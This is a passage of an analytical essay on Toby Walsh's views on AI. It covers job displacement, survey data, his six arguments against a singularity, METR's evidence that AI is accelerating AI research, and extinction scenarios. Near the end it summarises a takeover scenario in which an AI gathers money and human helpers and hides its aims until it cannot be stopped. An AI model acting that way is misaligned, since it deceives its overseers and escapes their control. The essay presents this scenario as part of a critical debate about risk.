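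Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries, because timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused the change. Employment in the two had grown together before ChatGPT. Afterwards it stalled or shrank in call centres but kept growing in other white-collar work, so a general downturn is an unlikely explanation. Of the call-centre workers who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is a mild form of the outcome Walsh feared, in which new work exists but displaced workers rarely get it.

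The Philippines is a partial exception. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, although entry-level opportunities are a concern. The industry does much more than run call centres, so its growth does not contradict the global decline. AI may even help it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when technology reduces language barriers. Jobs could then move to cheaper countries before being automated.

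The effect on jobs across whole economies is still modest. The Korean news site Newsway (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the US economy to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035 (*Employment Projections*, 2026). This may prove too optimistic if AI keeps improving quickly, but so far there is no sign in employment of the mass unemployment that people often infer from the 47% figure.

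### What experts and the public now expect

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, asked about the next 20 years, the same length of time as Walsh's question. According to Entrepreneur's *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish*, Pew surveyed more than 5,400 US adults and more than 1,000 experts who had spoken at AI conferences. The survey ran between August and October 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.

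In Pew's survey, the public was again more worried overall. 64% of the public and 39% of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, while 5% and 19% expected more. But the pattern for individual occupations had changed. In 2017, the non-experts had been about 20 points more likely than the experts to think machines could take over lawyers' work. In Pew's survey, 38% of the experts expected fewer jobs for lawyers, compared with 23% of the public, and 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The two groups agreed almost exactly about cashiers and journalists, and the public was more pessimistic about teachers and doctors.

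Pew asked about the number of jobs, while Walsh asked what machines could do. A person could believe that AI will do most legal research and still expect more lawyers. The reversal on lawyers therefore suggests, but does not prove, that experts and the public have swapped views.

Pew's results also complicate the link Walsh found between expecting human-level AI sooner and thinking more jobs could be automated. More recent surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute found that the American public expects slower progress in AI than experts do, yet the public expected more job losses than experts did in Pew's survey. One likely reason is that experts more often see AI as a tool for workers. 73% of them thought it would improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

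## Walsh's case against a singularity and his views on AI risk

Walsh has long expected AI to surpass people. In February 2016, a year before his survey, he predicted that this was "just 30 or 40 years away", or between 2046 and 2056. The AI experts in his survey gave HLMI, an easier milestone than surpassing people, a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. But Walsh doubted that a machine's ability to improve itself would lead to runaway growth in its intelligence.

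Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defined a technological singularity as the point when people build a machine that can redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

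Walsh gave six arguments against a singularity, and Yampolskiy (2017) answered each one in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Their views were fairly close. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published much the same arguments in 2015 but leaned towards a singularity happening. He thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply.

Both had to argue without an agreed measure of intelligence. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, their intelligence is growing exponentially, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady growth. Walsh pointed this out and then assumed that some reasonable scale exists.

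### Speed and the human level

Computers are much faster than brains, but Walsh argued that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training. Yampolskiy objected that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. His better example was the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster.

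Speed helps the processor only because a working speech program already exists. Walsh's argument therefore works against a machine that lacks an ability altogether, but not against one that already has it. If an AI that could already do a researcher's job ran ten times faster, it would do ten years of thinking in one year, although its experiments might still take as long as before.

Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is part of a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people, and "human level" could mean the level of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Some proponents of a singularity answer that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh thought this assumed the conclusion that people are clever enough to design a machine that could start the process.

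Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a simple universal computer can compute anything that a person with unlimited time and paper could. This does not help much, because an ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, apart from its limited memory, and it does not redesign itself. A better answer is that the relevant threshold is skill at AI research. People have enough of it to make progress, so a machine as good as the best researchers should be able to make progress too, though not necessarily quickly.

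### Whether AI can improve AI

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being able to improve how one learns it. The philosopher David Chalmers had written that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and go further. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but a network that recognised speech better was no better at designing networks. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves," he wrote; people had improved them, with difficulty.

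He drew a parallel with human learning. People find it easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and raw IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. When Walsh republished the article in *AI Magazine* in 2017, he cut a sentence from this passage that repeated the myth that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that nobody can rewrite or copy a brain. Yampolskiy listed the ability to be rewritten and copied among the advantages of software.

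Yampolskiy replied directly that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve its successors if improvement is possible. He still called this objection probably the strongest of the six, because whether such improvement is possible was speculation. His reply also doesn't cover AI that is good at some parts of research and poor at others, as current AI is.

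Walsh's description of deep learning is now out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much the company's models speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

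Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. The tests measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

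The models did less well at work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gives some support to Walsh's distinction, since finding a better way for machines to learn requires judgment about which ideas are worth trying. But AI can speed up research without doing every part of it. In an August 2026 interview, the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, Walsh said that AI helps him prove theories, and that scientists who don't use it will fall behind because others will work much faster.

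AI can speed up research without causing runaway growth. Suppose each generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. If AI doubles the speed of research once, every later generation takes six months, and progress is faster but steady. If every generation doubles the speed again, development times fall to 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. In practice, a limit such as the supply of chips would slow progress long before then. Measuring one doubling doesn't show which pattern research is following.

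Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the second possibility seriously. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Nobody has shown that the acceleration compounds, and the time horizons are not enough to establish it. They are growing exponentially, but they already were when people still did nearly all AI research, and more money and computing power also lengthen them.

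### Diminishing returns

Early AI systems often improved quickly and then stalled, and Walsh thought self-improving machines might do the same. A machine could improve itself forever without getting very far. In his example, a machine starts at a level of 1, gains 1/2, and then gains half as much each time. It reaches 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, but never passes 2.

The example depends heavily on the number Walsh chose. If the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the last, the ceiling is 1 + g/(1 − r). With g = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the ceiling is 1 + 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With r = 0.99, it is 51. Returns diminish in all these cases, but the designers would find little reassurance in a machine 51 times as intelligent as they are, if such a ratio is meaningful.

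Yampolskiy replied that diminishing gains need not lead to a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, although each term is smaller than the last. The table compares this sum with Walsh's example and with exponential growth. Every row starts at 1 and has a first gain of 1/2.

| Size of each later gain | Level after 10 gains | Level after 50 gains | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
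| Half the last gain | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 of the last gain | 4.26 | 5.97 | 6 |
| 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on | 3.02 | 4.52 | None |
| Half the current level | 57.7 | 638 million | None |

Yampolskiy's series has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it takes 226 gains to pass 6. It shows that diminishing returns don't have to lead to a limit, but it doesn't support a singularity, which needs gains that keep pace with the level already reached. Yampolskiy also suggested that returns might not diminish at all, because a better machine might make more valuable discoveries. He thought this was just as possible as diminishing returns.

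Walsh took a second version of the argument from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen used the term "complexity brake" to describe how research tends to need ever more specialised knowledge as it goes deeper. Even if AI improved exponentially, the problems it had to solve to improve further might get harder even faster.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against a ceiling close to present abilities, but it is little evidence about a distant one. If each gain is 0.9 of the last, the first three are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, which would look much like constant progress in noisy measurements. The sums also leave out time. A machine that made its 50 gains in a few weeks would get close to its ceiling before anyone could react, even though its growth was never exponential.

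### Limits of intelligence and computation

No machine can send a signal faster than light or predict exactly when an atom will decay. Walsh suggested that intelligence may have further limits that emerge from its complexity, just as brain size seems to limit how many stable relationships a primate can maintain. He conceded that machines probably have much higher physical limits than brains, and that human intelligence may be far below the maximum. He claimed only that the maximum was not necessarily far above us. Yampolskiy answered that it may be too far away to matter in practice, but neither had evidence of where it lies.

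Walsh's last argument came from the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, and others require computation that grows faster than computing power. For example, if a computer can try every ordering of at most 20 items in a given time, one 1,000 times faster could handle only 22, because 22 items have 462 times as many orderings as 20, and 23 have more than 10,000 times as many. Walsh himself raised the main objection, that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice, but he noted that these have limits too.

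Yampolskiy agreed that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent. He was too hopeful to suggest that quantum computers would avoid most of the other limits, since nobody knows how they could solve the hardest search problems efficiently. His main point is still right. The same limits apply to people, and a machine could far surpass human intelligence without solving any problem that is impossible for both.

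None of the six arguments rules out a singularity, and Walsh claimed only that they make one improbable. They also have little bearing on whether AI that surpassed people gradually would be safe. In 2016 he expected that, without a singularity, AI would have a less dramatic effect than optimists or pessimists predicted, but he still wanted society to start planning for AI's impact on work and war.

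### From autonomous weapons to extinction

In July 2015 Walsh helped launch an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In August 2017 he organised another, in which the founders of more than 100 AI and robotics companies urged the United Nations to prevent an arms race in such weapons. His concern did not depend on machines becoming highly intelligent. In the Goethe-Institut's short profile *Toby Walsh*, he described his worst AI nightmare as "dumb, stupid killer robots", especially in the hands of terrorists and despots.

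Walsh also wrote about human extinction in a 2023 essay, saying in its title that he was not worried. He returned to the subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague of Coxon's, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. A RAND researcher wrote in Scientific American that forecasters have often put the chance at 0 to 10% for the whole period to 2100. In his Australian Human Rights Institute article, *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh ranks five scenarios roughly from least to most probable.

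Walsh thought a superintelligence was least likely to cause harm by a method that people cannot foresee. The argument for such a method is that only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do. Walsh found this argument annoying, and his answer addressed only when the danger might arrive. He wrote that superintelligence is "still perhaps some distance away", but admitted that AI's recent solution of a famous mathematics problem might leave readers less optimistic.

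The next example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI given the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The AI does this because its designers specified its goal badly, not because it is hostile to humanity.

The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises the more concrete scenarios. AI might help to create a pandemic, though Walsh notes that diseases that spread easily tend to be less deadly. It might also set off a nuclear war, by interfering with command systems or by giving the armed forces false intelligence. Walsh does not think that isolating those systems from the internet would fully protect them. The third scenario is social disruption through misinformation.

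The more probable scenarios thus depend less on superintelligence, which fits Walsh's long-standing worry about fairly stupid machines in the wrong hands. But a probable scenario may still be unlikely to kill everyone. Misinformation, for example, is already a problem, but it is much easier to see how it could contribute to a war than how it could end the species.

### Whether intelligence brings power

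Walsh objects to the paperclip scenario mainly because it equates intelligence with power. An AI that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. He argues that such obstacles prevent even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already made the strongest counterargument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a year before Walsh's article. They argue that intelligence is a way of getting power. An AI with internet access could earn or steal money, persuade or pay people to act for it, and conceal its aims until nobody could stop it, and it would have no reason to apply for planning permission. They also answer the complaint Walsh makes about unforeseeable methods by pointing out that a beginner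 who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win.

Both authors lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Problem* (2024), the institute's researchers express the view that smarter-than-human AI would cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed it this decade.

Their reply works well against Walsh's example, because courts and protesters can oppose only what they know about. It is less convincing as proof that the AI would win. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas a plan to take over the world would depend on many people and machines, any of which might fail or give it away. The AI might also have rivals. How much friction would help depends largely on how quickly the AI became more capable. People would have many chances to notice failed attempts and respond if it improved over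 decades, but they might have none if it improved within weeks. Walsh's confidence in institutions therefore rests partly on his case against a singularity, which the evidence of faster AI research has weakened.

### *God AI*

Walsh discusses these questions at greater length in *God AI* (2026), his fifth book about AI, which came out in the United States on 1 December. In a review for the Australian publication The Point, Bill Browne reports that Walsh gives several reasons why human-level AI and superintelligence might be out of reach, but still expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime. One of the reasons is an analogy with bees, which have a kind of intelligence, but which nobody expects to create something cleverer than a bee. Walsh also describes the brain as three pounds of wrinkled fat that needs about as much energy as a dim light bulb, and sees no reason why silicon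 could not think as well.

Walsh explains why people are right to worry that AI could lead to extinction. One danger is what he calls the King Midas problem, the subject of an excerpt that Live Science published on 5 December. In Walsh (2026), *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, a badly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI has disastrous consequences, just as Midas's wish did when everything he touched turned to gold, exactly as he had asked. Bostrom's paperclip machine goes wrong in the same way. Walsh accepts that a powerful AI could pursue the wrong goal, but he doubts whether it could achieve it.

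The book repeats his charge that AI's promoters overrate intelligence and neglect power. Walsh points out that corporations are already superintelligent entities, created by people and more powerful than any individual. Apple, for example, can make an iPhone, which no one person could make from scratch. The comparison also supports his opponents, because many corporations have become very powerful despite courts, regulators and protests, often by hiring the people they needed and influencing the rules.

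Browne recommends the book, especially to people who are not worried enough, but he thinks its longest chapter, on existential risk, is its weakest. The chapter concentrates on remote threats that could kill everyone and passes over wars, famines and diseases that could kill millions or billions. Walsh concludes there that past extinctions offer "disappointingly modest" lessons. Later chapters deal with harm that AI is already doing in war, at work and through surveillance. Walsh also discussed such harms in a 2026 speech at Australia's National Press Club, where he accused the government of not regulating them adequately, Information Age reported.

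Browne's more serious criticism concerns Walsh's treatment of the people who fear extinction most. Walsh links their fears to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, dismisses most of these in a sentence each, and calls their adherents "white male geeks". Browne objects that this does not explain why their fears are wrong if Walsh's own are credible. The objection is fair, because people's identity and other beliefs are at most a reason to check their arguments carefully. Walsh's point about power and his case against runaway growth are real reasons to think extinction less likely, but they don't make the fear of it unreasonable.
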